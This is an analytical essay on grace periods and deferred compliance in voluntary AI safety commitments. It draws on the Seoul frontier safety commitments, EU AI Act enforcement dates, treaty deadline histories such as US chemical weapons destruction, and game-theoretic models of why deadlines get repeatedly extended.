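# Grace periods and deferred compliance in voluntary AI safety commitments

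## What a grace period is and when it has become a lasting deferral

A grace period is a stated time after joining a commitment during which a party does not yet have to meet a duty, or faces no penalty for failing to. Sixteen AI companies accepted a duty with a grace period at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. These frameworks are policies on how a developer tests its models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Four more companies joined later. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with a published framework, which left eight of the twenty without one.

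Some of those eight may only have been slow, while others may have abandoned the promise. The same doubt applies to many AI safety commitments, because signatories often get time before they must evaluate models, report to anyone or hire auditors. A delay has become a lasting deferral when those in charge keep renewing it with no credible end, when it turns into a permanent exemption, or when it ends because someone drops the duty.

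### The parts of a grace period

Someone must owe the duty, but the party that signs is not always the one that must change its behaviour. In *On Compliance*, an article on why states fall short of their treaties, Chayes and Chayes (1993) give the example of a promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent. The state signs, but power stations and drivers produce the emissions, so the state must first pass a law, write regulations and find people to enforce them. An AI company that promises to publish a framework is better placed to comply because it can write the document itself.

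The application date is the day a duty becomes binding, and the enforcement date is the first day someone may act against those who breach it. The two dates are often the same, but they differ under the European Union's AI Act for providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission explains that these providers had to comply from 2 August 2025, although its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026.

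It also matters who can extend the deadline. This can be a meeting of all the members, a regulator, a legislature or the party bound by the duty. There is always a default rule, written or not, that determines whether the duty binds or the delay continues if nobody makes a decision by the deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, has a deadline ("by the upcoming AI Summit in France") but no enforcer, penalty or procedure for extending it.

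Suppose the members of an agreement promise to have an outside auditor check their safety tests, but one developer never gets round to hiring an auditor.

| Date | Event | Position of the developer without an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | The developer joins | Owes nothing yet |
| 1 July 2030 | Last day to ask the other members for more time | Owes nothing yet |
| 1 January 2031 | Application date | In breach, but safe from penalties |
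| 1 January 2032 | Enforcement date | In breach and open to a penalty |
| 1 January 2035 | Final date | In breach, and nobody may extend any further |

The grace period here lasts two years. The developer has no duty for the first twelve months. The next twelve are a non-enforcement period, in which it has a duty but faces no penalty for breaching it.

Now suppose that in June 2030 the developer asks for time until 1 January 2033, and the other members cannot agree on an answer. If the duty binds by default, the developer must have its auditor on 1 January 2031 as planned. If the delay continues by default, the developer gets up to four extra years, two more than it asked for. The delay stops there only because the agreement sets a final date, which is a deadline that its own text forbids anyone to extend. Without a final date, the delay could last as long as the deadlock. The members could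 still change the final date by amending the agreement.

### Why negotiators grant them

Parties may be unable to comply at once. Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose, and that limited capacity and the slowness of social and economic change explain much of what looks like a violation. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their annual consumption of those substances. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to report. Careful drafters expect such a lag. The START treaty on nuclear arsenals, for example, spread its reductions over seven years, in phases of three, two and two years.

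This argument has force for some duties and very little for others. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, as Chayes and Chayes point out, so a ban of that kind needs no time for building capacity. Positive duties differ among themselves too. A large AI company can write a policy in months with the staff it has, whereas hiring an outside auditor depends on there being auditors able to do the work. (The companies that signed a White House accord in 2026 have given themselves until 31 December 2026 to hire one, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.)

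The standards a party is meant to follow may also not exist yet. When the European Parliament (2026) voted to postpone the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, the stated purpose was to have the necessary standards and support measures in place first. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, companies would otherwise lack a way to translate legal requirements into concrete processes. This is a sensible reason for a delay, but it makes the length of the delay depend on how quickly standards bodies work, which neither the regulator nor the companies fully control. The reason is also weaker when a party only has to publish what it already does.

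A period without penalties can help close that gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year before the EU enforces its rules for general-purpose models as time for providers to work with the AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission. The Commission says the office used the year to collect information and hold technical talks with providers about their risk assessments.

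Negotiators who want everyone to join also use deferral, often beginning with a light duty and adding to it later. Chayes and Chayes use the ozone regime as their standard example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation in research and the exchange of information. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later with a 50 percent cut in consumption of chlorofluorocarbons by 2000, and by June 1990 the parties had agreed to end consumption by that date. In this case, deferral led to stricter obligations.

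Some officials reason in the same way about AI. After a 2024 summit on military uses of AI, Giacomo Persi Paoli of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research warned that "going too fast, too soon" would put many countries off, as TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others* reported. He was speaking about the pace of rule-making in general, not a delayed start, so his remark supports grace periods only by analogy. About 30 of the governments present, including China's, declined to endorse the summit's document even though he described it as incremental.

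Some of these reasons last longer than others. If a later start was offered to persuade a party to sign, that reason ends once the party has signed, and it does not justify a second delay unless the party threatens to leave. A lack of capacity or standards can persist past the first deadline, but outsiders can check whether it has.

### Five ways of putting a duty off

The simplest way to defer compliance is to miss the deadline, letting it pass unmet without deciding to extend it, as some of the Seoul companies did. There is then no new date and usually no reason on record, so observers have to infer the party's intentions from its silence.

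An extension that a party must request leaves a clearer record. The party asks, whoever has the authority decides, and everyone knows the new deadline. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, gave the United States more time to destroy its stockpile. The other parties can also refuse the next request, though they may still agree.

Some agreements instead give certain parties longer to comply from the beginning, as the Montreal Protocol does for developing countries. Such a party is not late while its own period runs. Any trouble comes from disputes over who belongs in the favoured group and for how long.

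A duty can also be formally in force but have no effect on some of those it covers. Non-enforcement spares everyone from penalties for a time. Grandfathering exempts things that already exist, such as models on the market, either temporarily or permanently. The EU used both at once. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported in August 2025 that providers of new general-purpose models had duties immediately but faced no penalties for a year, while providers of older models had until 2027 to adapt them.

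Finally, someone may change the rule or the promise itself. A legislature can write a later date into the law, and a company can rewrite its own policy. The Seoul text allows this: the companies' approaches "may evolve" so long as they explain the changes in public. Of the five ways, this is the hardest to detect by counting breaches, because nothing is overdue once the new wording takes effect, and a company that was about to break its old promise may fully comply with the new one.

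### Four outcomes and a hard case

Whichever way a party puts a duty off, the case ends, or stands at present, in one of four outcomes:

- met on time
- met late
- still extended
- exempted or dropped

Only the last two can count as lasting deferral. A dropped duty always counts, and an exemption counts if it is permanent. A duty whose deadline is still being extended counts only if the extensions have no credible end.

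Lateness is measured from the first deadline the party accepted, because otherwise any extension would make a late party count as on time. A developing country that was given a longer period when it joined is on time if it meets its own deadline. "Still extended" must also cover deadlines missed without an extension, because compliance is still delayed.

"Met" is the least precise term in the scheme. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria and concluded that vague wording makes it difficult to tell whether companies have kept the commitments in them. A company that publishes a weak framework has still met a duty to publish one. Doing what the framework promises is a separate duty with its own outcome. Some documents are borderline. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*,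 notes that IBM has summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung has published a framework for AI on devices, but it counts neither among the published frameworks.

The test is harder to apply to the American chemical weapons. The United States joined the convention in 1997 with a declared stockpile of nearly 30,000 metric tons and ten years to destroy it. The 2007 deadline was later moved to 2012 (Common Dreams, *Years Behind Schedule, US Destroys Last Chemical Weapons Stockpile*), and the United States missed that one too. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) gives the last deadline as 30 September 2023. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, confirmed that the last declared munition was destroyed on 7 July 2023 and called this "a historic success of multilateralism" (OPCW, 2023). The United States finished twelve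 weeks before the last deadline, but eleven years after the 2012 deadline and sixteen years after the one it first accepted.

The outcome is "met late" rather than lasting deferral, even though the country overran a ten-year period by sixteen years, because an observer during the delay could still believe the work would end. Inspectors were verifying the destruction, and less and less remained to be destroyed. The final date concerned only two of the nine original sites, in Kentucky and Colorado. People could also name a cause for the delay. The head of the citizens' commission at the Kentucky site told Rozei that the main difficulty had been persuading the military to give up incineration for another method. If the work had stopped in 2012 and the country had merely set a new date, the same observer, having already seen two dates missed, would have had good grounds to call it lasting deferral.

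Any judgment of a delay that is still running is therefore provisional. Chayes and Chayes warn that measuring compliance at a single moment can mislead, and *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* adds that states may join a regime expecting to fall short at first, while the law still changes their behaviour over time. For example, METR placed Nvidia among the companies without a framework in an earlier copy of the Seoul list, but Nvidia had published one by December 2025.

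Late compliance can still do harm, however. Rozei reports that American officials worried Iran, Syria and Russia would cite the delays as proof of hypocrisy. A nerve-agent rocket that should have been destroyed in 2007 could still be destroyed in 2023, but a developer that promised to test a model before release cannot make up for missing that test years later, when the model has been in use throughout and a newer one has probably replaced it. When a duty is tied to a particular moment like this, meeting it late may be little better than dropping it.

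### What the known cases can show

The regimes with the best-documented deadlines, such as those for chemical weapons, landmines, nuclear safeguards, ozone, trade and financial auditing, are not a random sample. They are well known partly because their deadlines caused trouble or because their success was unusual, while routine on-time compliance is rarely studied. The AI commitments are few and recent.

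There is also no reliable overall rate to compare the cases with. Chayes and Chayes hold that nobody can verify the general level of compliance with international agreements, and they ask how one would score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but always respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The known cases can show how a particular delay came to be renewed and which rule, if any, ended it, but the share of them that ended badly is a poor guide to how often grace periods end badly in general.

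## The argument that a first extension leads to more

A grantor, meaning whoever has the power to extend a deadline, can end up extending the same one several times without ever having planned to. The usual explanation lies in the incentives on both sides, and it has four premises:

1. Preparing for the duty costs the party something now.
2. At the deadline, enforcing the duty against an unprepared party costs the grantor more than extending.
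3. The party foresees this.
4. Nothing outside their relationship changes the grantor's choice.

If all four hold, the party does not prepare and the grantor extends the deadline. Both face the same choice at the new deadline, so the grantor extends it again. This can happen even when both sides act in good faith, since the party may want to comply eventually and the grantor may intend to enforce the deadline when setting it.

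### A worked example

Suppose a company joins a scheme that requires it to have an outside auditor by a certain date. Finding and paying one would leave the company 4 units worse off. If the date arrives and the company has no auditor, the grantor can either penalise it or give it more time. The penalty would leave the company 10 units worse off and drive it out of the scheme, and losing the company would leave the grantor 6 units worse off. An extension would leave the grantor 3 units worse off, because the other members would complain and the scheme would look weaker.

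| What happens | Cost to the company | Cost to the grantor |
|---|---|---|
| The company prepares | 4 | 0 |
| The company does not prepare and the grantor enforces | 10 | 6 |
| The company does not prepare and the grantor extends | 0 | 3 |

If a company is unprepared at the deadline, the grantor compares 6 with 3 and extends. The company can work this out in advance, so it compares 4 with 0 and does not prepare.

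The threat fails even though the penalty is more than twice the cost of preparing. If the company believed the threat, it would prepare, and the grantor would lose nothing. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that someone who makes a threat or promise will no longer want to carry it out when the time comes.

Companies are seldom certain whether a grantor will allow an extension. Let p be the probability the company assigns to getting one. If it does not prepare, it pays 10 unless it gets the extension, so its expected cost is 10(1 − p). Preparing costs 4, so the company prepares only if 10(1 − p) is more than 4, which means p is below 0.6. If p is 0.5, waiting has an expected cost of 5 and the company prepares. If p is 0.7, the expected cost is 3 and it waits.

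A company will prepare only if it thinks the probability of an extension is below a threshold, which equals 1 minus the ratio of the cost of preparing to the penalty. With a cost of 4 and a penalty of 10, the threshold is 0.6. Doubling the penalty to 20 raises it to 0.8, while doubling the cost to 8 instead lowers it to 0.2. A company that is sure of an extension will not prepare, however large the penalty is.

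The company may doubt that it will get an extension because it doesn't know the grantor's position. Another member might have threatened to resign over any leniency, so that extending would mean a loss of 8 for the grantor. The grantor would then enforce, since its loss from enforcing is only 6. The company prepares if it thinks the chance that the grantor is in that position is above 40 percent.

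### What one round leaves out

A single extension is not obviously a mistake on these numbers, since the two sides together lose 3 from it and 4 from preparation. The case against it depends on repetition, since they lose 6 from two extensions, and on people outside the scheme. If the auditor would have caught a dangerous flaw in a model, the public bears the harm from the delay, which the table leaves out.

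Repeated extensions also change the grantor's calculation, and can favor enforcement. Assume that the grantor loses 6 in total if enforcement drives the company away, and 3 each time it grants an extension. Two extensions then equal the loss from enforcing once, and a third makes leniency worse. If the grantor multiplies losses by d for each period of delay, an endless series of extensions adds up to a loss of 3/(1 − d), which is more than 6 when d exceeds one half. A grantor that looks this far ahead would enforce at the first deadline, and the company would expect this and prepare.

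So the four premises do not quite guarantee a second extension. The grantor must also look only a short way ahead, perhaps because the officials in charge expect to leave before the next deadline or believe each time that this extension will be the last, unless the company's absence hurts the scheme in every period, with a loss of 6 each time. In that case, extending does less damage than refusing, however far ahead the grantor looks.

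The single round also leaves out how one extension affects expectations about the next. Suppose the company puts p at 0.5 and tries to hire an auditor, but no qualified auditor has time. The grantor has a good reason to extend the deadline, and does so. The company now puts the chance of another extension at 0.7, as does every other member that saw the first one. When auditors become available, the company no longer thinks hiring one is worthwhile.

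If granting a first extension changes what parties expect, it can cause the second. In the basic example, the same costs lead to the same choice at each deadline, so the first extension is only a sign of those costs. A grantor considering an honest request needs to know which situation it is in, because refusing has a future benefit only if leniency itself changes expectations.

Finally, the cost of preparing to comply may change during a delay. It may fall once standards exist and auditors have gained experience, and the savings then offset part of the harm from the delay. It may also rise. *Impatience, International Competitiveness, and Political Constraints* (Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg, 2004) describes how the Mexican textile industry put off modernising for decades behind rising tariffs, then lost most of its firms when tariffs were cut after 1985.

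### Where the argument comes from

The general form of the problem comes from macroeconomics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagine a government that doesn't want houses built on a flood plain. Once houses are there, however, its best option is to build dams and levees to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. If people had believed the government would refuse to protect the houses, they wouldn't have built them. When the problem involves a deadline, the unprepared parties correspond to the houses and the extension to the dams.

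They state the point formally with two periods. The government chooses policies π1 and π2, the public makes decisions x1 and x2, and S measures how well society does. The public chooses x1 partly by guessing π2. When the second period arrives, x1 lies in the past, so the government picks the best π2 for the situation it finds. It thereby ignores one term:

(∂x1/∂π2) × (∂S/∂x1 + ∂S/∂x2 · ∂x2/∂x1)

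The term before the multiplication sign measures how strongly early decisions respond to the later policy that people expect. The term in the second bracket measures how much those early decisions matter to society, both directly and through later decisions. Unless one term is zero, choosing the best policy at each moment gives a worse overall result than a rule fixed in advance. The grantor of a grace period can therefore safely decide each request on its merits only if parties do not look ahead, or if it makes no difference whether they prepare.

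Kydland and Prescott do not blame officials, and their argument holds even if officials are not "stupid or evil" or short-sighted. It rests on the fairly weak assumption that people can partly predict what the government will do, rather than that they have perfect foresight.

Trade protection is a closer parallel to a grace period. A government shelters an industry from imports to give it time to modernise, and threatens to open the market afterwards. In 1991 the economist Aaron Tornell, quoted by Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg, described how a protected firm decides how much to invest. A firm that invests too little gets its protection renewed and saves the cost of the capital, but forgoes the lower production costs the investment would have brought. The firm underinvests if the gains exceed that loss at the margin.

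Matsuyama's *Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game* (1990) models such a government and firm in a game with no fixed end. Its result is less pessimistic than the four premises suggest. In one equilibrium, the government gives the best temporary protection and would carry out the threats behind it if the firm kept to the same plan. But this equilibrium fails a stricter test because it is not "renegotiation-proof", which means roughly that both sides would prefer to make a new plan if things went wrong. The threat can therefore work if the parties cannot renegotiate, but members of a voluntary scheme usually can.

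*Credibility of Protection and Incentives to Innovate* (Miyagiwa and Ohno, 1999) examines how the timing of a firm's investment in innovation depends on when it expects protection to end. If the firm expects the government to extend protection should it fail to innovate by the end date, it invests less than it would under free trade, and its investment eventually falls to zero as the date approaches. An ordinary deadline might be expected to produce a last-minute rush instead. The firm also invests less than under free trade if it suspects that the government will withdraw protection early once the firm innovates. A grantor would create the same problem by shortening the grace period of whoever is ready first.

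The Hungarian economist János Kornai reached a related idea, the soft budget constraint, by studying socialist economies. Gérard Roland, in an appreciation that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), explains that state enterprises that made losses would never shut down. Because they did not fear closure, they barely responded to prices and kept demanding more, which helped cause general shortages. Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, objects to confining the concept to rescues of loss-making socialist firms, and Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, compare it with other problems of commitment over time.

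Kornai extends the argument to a whole economy. Rescuing one factory matters little, but when managers throughout an economy expect rescue, they behave differently than they would if firms could fail. Deadlines can weaken in the same way. Once all the members of a scheme expect extensions, refusing one member will look unfair, which makes the deadline harder to enforce.

These works show that repeated extension makes sense for both sides under certain conditions. Critics of the argument mostly dispute how often those conditions hold.

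### Parties that cannot prepare, or do not calculate

Chayes and Chayes attribute much non-compliance to unclear treaty language, incapacity and slow change, so they would reject a model in which a party weighs 4 against 10(1 − p).

If they are right about a given case, the argument is wrong to assume that the party could prepare if it chose to pay for it. A company that cannot find an auditor cannot prepare by spending 4, and a company that cannot tell what counts as an adequate safety test does not know what to spend the 4 on. A penalty of 10 would hurt either company without getting it audited, so the grantor should extend the deadline and also clarify the rule or help train auditors.

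They also doubt that parties keep recalculating whether to comply. This matters because the argument assumes that a party foresees an extension and acts on it. Analysis takes up officials' time, so governments save it for urgent questions and otherwise follow the established rule. Bureaucracies work by routine, and an official who argues for outright violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and sometimes discover those interests while negotiating. A party that behaves this way may start preparing to comply as soon as it signs, even if it expects an extension.

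This objection has limits, and Chayes and Chayes acknowledge one of them. They adopt the general propensity to comply as a background assumption because it helps them study how to improve compliance. The assumption does not show whether a particular party is unable to comply or merely unwilling. Existing routines can also make a new duty harder to fulfill. In a company used to releasing models quickly, someone who wants to wait for an audit may have to persuade everyone else.

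In practice, it is also hard to tell from outside whether a company was unable to comply or chose not to. A company that could not hire an auditor looks much like one that did not try, and a company that did not try has a strong incentive to say that it could not.

### Whether good compliance is good news

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment plays little part in this. But they argue that this doesn't show punishment is unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to sign and most treaties require only "modest departures" from what the states would have done anyway.

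Their illustration is a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. Orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces. To learn anything from the mistakes, she would have to account for how difficult the music was.

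For treaties, the counterpart of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating this from the situation when the states signed or from the trend before then, though they admit either estimate is crude.

They then show why depth should matter, using a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from keeping the treaty. A cut of 5 percent holds if each country would answer a breach with two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of retaliating forever cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, including how much the countries value the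 future, but the link between deeper cuts and longer retaliation does not depend on the exact numbers.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Chayes and Chayes may well describe most duties correctly, since most are shallow, while Downs and colleagues describe what to expect from the demanding ones. Downs and colleagues show that there is very little evidence of deep cooperation succeeding without enforcement, though this does not prove that it fails. In the worked example, depth corresponds to the cost of preparing. If a duty costs the company 1 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the company prepares even when it thinks an extension is quite likely.

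The distinction matters for AI commitments because some of their duties require companies to change their behavior much more than others. A company that would have written a safety framework anyway gives up almost nothing by promising to publish one. It gives up far more by letting an outside auditor examine its tests or by holding back a finished model. A good record of publishing frameworks is therefore weak evidence that the same companies will meet a deadline for audits.

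### Whether an extension has to be free

Chayes and Chayes support the argument's premise that enforcing a deadline burdens the grantor more than extending it. They describe military and economic sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, which is why states seldom use them. In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, they add that retaliating against a violator may lose a state that party's support later. A grantor that thinks this way will nearly always extend the deadline.

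Enforcement can become the better choice when other members might follow the first company's example. If five companies would each skip preparation after seeing the first one excused, the grantor saves 3 today but risks five more extensions at a loss of 3 each, or 15 in all. It may then do better to enforce and lose 6, but only if enforcement persuades the others to prepare and does not lead them to leave as well.

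The worked example also assumes that the company gives up nothing for its extension, which none of the four premises mentions. The political scientists Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modeled trade agreements without that assumption. In their model, governments cannot know what pressures they will face at home. An escape clause lets a government suspend its obligations for a time and return afterwards, if it gives something up in return. They conclude that such a clause can make cooperation last, because a government in difficulty uses the clause and stays in the agreement instead of breaking it altogether.

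The same logic applies to the company and its auditor. Suppose an extension costs the company 5, and preparing costs 4 in a normal year but 7 in a bad year, when auditors are scarce. In a normal year the company prepares, since 4 is less than 5. In a bad year it buys the extension, since 5 is less than 7, and it prepares when conditions return to normal. The grantor can therefore grant every request without inviting repeated ones. This works only if the price of an extension lies between the normal and bad-year costs of preparing. At a price of 3 the company would buy an extension every year, and at 8 it would never buy one, even in a bad year.

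World trade law has a similar escape clause. It allows "safeguards", which Bown and Crowley (2005) describe as temporary tariffs or quotas that protect a domestic industry from fair foreign competition when imports have increased. Antidumping duties, by contrast, respond to prices that a government considers unfair. Bown and Crowley also observe that the rules on safeguards favour the same industries that already seek protection through antidumping law. A clause meant for emergencies may therefore attract industries that regularly seek protection.

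Requiring compensation for an extension solves the problem only if someone collects it. At the deadline, a company that threatens to leave can ask the grantor to waive the compensation of 5, and a grantor that values the company's membership at 6 will be tempted to agree. Time inconsistency then returns in the decision whether to collect. Governments in a trade agreement have a reason to compensate their partners anyway, since they want those partners to keep their markets open. An AI company has a similar reason only if its rivals' compliance depends on its own.

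### Pressure from outside

The premise that nothing outside the relationship matters is probably the easiest to defeat. Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg review the work on temporary protection and conclude that it points to the need for a third party, such as an international treaty or the GATT, the postwar trade agreement. A government that has bound itself to other countries can truthfully tell its firms that it would now face serious consequences if it extended their protection. In the worked example, if an outsider imposes a penalty of more than 3 for extending, the grantor will enforce instead.

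Watching the party more closely is no substitute for this. According to the same review, a 1995 paper by Wright found that the time inconsistency persists even when everyone can observe the firm's effort and costs. The grantor prefers to extend even when it knows that the party has done nothing.

However, firms may fail to prepare even when a deadline is credible. Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg modeled two domestic firms that know exactly when foreign competition will arrive. New technology takes several periods to install and costs more than the old technology at first. Patient firms adopt it in time. A sufficiently impatient firm gives too little weight to later profits, does not invest, and shuts down when the market opens. If the government opens the market before either firm could finish installing the technology, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm tries, however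 patient they are.

That last result complicates the case for preventing repeated extensions by allowing less time. A party that cannot be ready by the deadline gains nothing by starting, unless it expects credit for partial progress. When the deadline arrives, it is as unprepared as a party that was counting on leniency all along.

### A model of voluntary AI safety commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies. In its model, pairs of developers race to complete a number of development steps and win a large prize. Each step costs something to complete safely. Skipping safety removes that cost and makes a developer s times as fast, but risks a disaster that destroys the developer's own gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, and the model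 tracks which behaviour spreads.

The risk of disaster determines whether safe or unsafe work is better for developers as a group. In most of the runs, s is 1.5, which puts the boundaries at risks of about 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe work is better both for each developer and for the group. Above 78 percent, safe work is better for both. In between, the group would do better if everyone worked safely, but developers drift towards unsafe work, so this is the range where a commitment is needed.

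Before racing, two developers may agree to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and a developer that refuses faces no sanction. If a developer accepts and then works unsafely, its partner or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down, though a partner that does this also slows itself. Some developers cheat on their agreements, and some keep them but leave punishment to others. Developers that punish cheating work safely only with a partner that has also committed, and race unsafely against everyone else.

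The option to commit improved outcomes at both low and middle levels of risk. Where the risk was low, developers that openly declined to commit came to dominate, and they avoided the sanctions that would have held them back if all unsafe work could be punished. In the lower part of the middle range, developers that committed and punished cheats became the most common type. At higher risks, developers that worked safely without any agreement took over. Unsafe work in the middle range was rarer than with punishment alone, especially when punishing others was a heavy burden on the punisher. Cheats survived when punishment was inefficient, so Han and colleagues stress that broken commitments must be punished effectively, perhaps by damaging the violator's public reputation.

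The result is encouraging for a scheme with grace periods, but conditional. The model has no deadlines, and nobody can ask for more time. More importantly, its punishers always punish, whether they are a partner following a fixed strategy or an institution that is outside the race and loses nothing in it. The argument about extensions depends on how a grantor decides whether penalizing an unprepared member is worth it, and the model leaves that decision out.

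When Han and colleagues halved the institution's sanction in their model, commitments did less to promote safety in the middle range. Waiving a full sanction half the time should have a roughly similar effect, which hints at what would happen if grantors wavered. The model counts only the developers' own gains and losses. If it also counted harm to the public from a disaster, safe work would be worth requiring at lower risks than the model indicates.

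In the worked example, the company loses 10 if the grantor enforces, and the grantor loses 6 because the company leaves. The model bears directly on this threat to leave, because in it rivals race unsafely against a developer outside any agreement, so that developer cannot profit from their caution. If AI companies behaved this way, staying outside would be less attractive, and a grantor would have less reason to fear that a penalty would drive members away.

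### What each premise predicts

Each premise leaves different traces in the record of a real scheme.

| Premise | What cases should show if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing costs something now | Parties meet light duties on time and put off expensive ones | Parties put off cheap duties just as often |
| Enforcing costs the grantor more than extending | Penalties are rare, and members whose departure would hurt most get extensions most easily | Grantors refuse or penalise important members |
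| The party foresees this | Work slows as the deadline nears, and other members slacken after seeing an extension | Work goes on at the same pace while a request is pending |
| Nothing outside changes the grantor's choice | The grantor keeps extending on much the same grounds | A deadline holds after a court, a customer or another government makes extending costly |

A single extension is usually consistent with both this argument and rival explanations, such as incapacity. A company's behaviour after the stated obstacle is gone is better evidence. If a company said it lacked an auditor or a technical standard, and it acts soon after one becomes available, incapacity explains the delay well. If it instead finds a new reason to wait, the better explanation is that it expects another extension. The United States kept destroying its chemical weapons through its extensions, which supports incapacity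 as the explanation in that case.

Some AI commitments, such as the Seoul commitments, give nobody the power to extend a deadline or penalise a company for missing it. A company that misses the date is therefore in much the same position as one that is certain of an extension. The probability of an extension, p, is in effect 1 from the start, so the company's only reasons to prepare are its own wish to comply and outside pressure.

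## Deadlines that pass without any decision

Sometimes a deadline passes and nobody extends it or declares a breach, so the duty formally remains in place. The Seoul commitments are the fullest AI example. Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework even though there was no penalty for missing the date, which gives some idea of how well a deadline works on its own.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

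The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The British government's page for the commitments records additions to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Any company that joined that week had almost no grace period, though the new signatories may have agreed earlier.

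In AGORA's copy of the text, the companies make eight numbered commitments. They promise to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe how they will keep risks below them. They commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below the thresholds. The remaining commitments are to keep improving these methods, assign responsibility for them inside the company, be open with the public, and explain how outsiders are involved, if at all.

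Publishing a framework is the only commitment with a deadline, and the framework is how a company shows that it is keeping the others. A company that misses the deadline may still be testing its models carefully in private, but it has not published the evidence it promised.

The commitments also cover only frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a company with less advanced models could excuse itself by reasoning that it has nothing to report. Yet every signatory promised to publish, and some spoke as if they expected to. The UK government's announcement included a statement, under the name of Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman, about looking forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit. METR later listed Inflection among the companies without a framework.

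### Who published, and when

METR compared three companies' policies in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025. Its December 2025 edition covers the same twelve. Some of the nine added policies may have existed before August 2024, but others appeared very close to the deadline. Meta published its framework in the week before the summit, and xAI released a draft on the day it opened.

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
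|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Draft by March 2025, finished framework in August | xAI |
| Another kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nvidia may have published its framework slightly after the deadline. The earlier copy of METR's list includes xAI's draft of 10 February but not Nvidia's framework, though METR may have been slow to notice it.

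Between March and December no further company published a framework that METR counts. The deadline seems to have prompted the companies that were willing to write a framework, and then to have stopped having an effect. Its effect is hard to separate from the summit's, since a company might want something to show at a large public event even without a deadline. The summit gave latecomers little reason to hurry. Wilhelm (2025), in a column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, observed that speakers at the summit stressed the benefits of AI over its risks, which left the future of the commitments uncertain.

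Sources disagree about one of the six missing companies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as having published a framework and begun to implement it, but METR lists the company as not having published one. The two organisations may disagree about what counts as a framework, or METR may have missed a document. If the institute is right, thirteen companies have published frameworks.

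Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 as finding that twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025. This count measures something different from the earlier figure of twelve, and the companies may not be the same.

By METR's count, six companies were still without a framework ten months after the deadline. Their outcome so far is "still extended". It is hard to say whether they have reached lasting deferral, because nobody has renewed their deadline and METR's list does not record any of them as having dropped the promise. Little suggests that the delay is ending, either. During the American delay in destroying chemical weapons, inspectors could watch the stockpile shrink, but outsiders have no similar way to track progress on a framework that a company has not published.

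### Punctual frameworks can be weak

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen signatories against each component of the promise and gave them letter grades. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), which carried the group's press release nine days after the deadline, ten of the sixteen had failed to publicly fulfil every component. Six received an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B-, and the group found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete.

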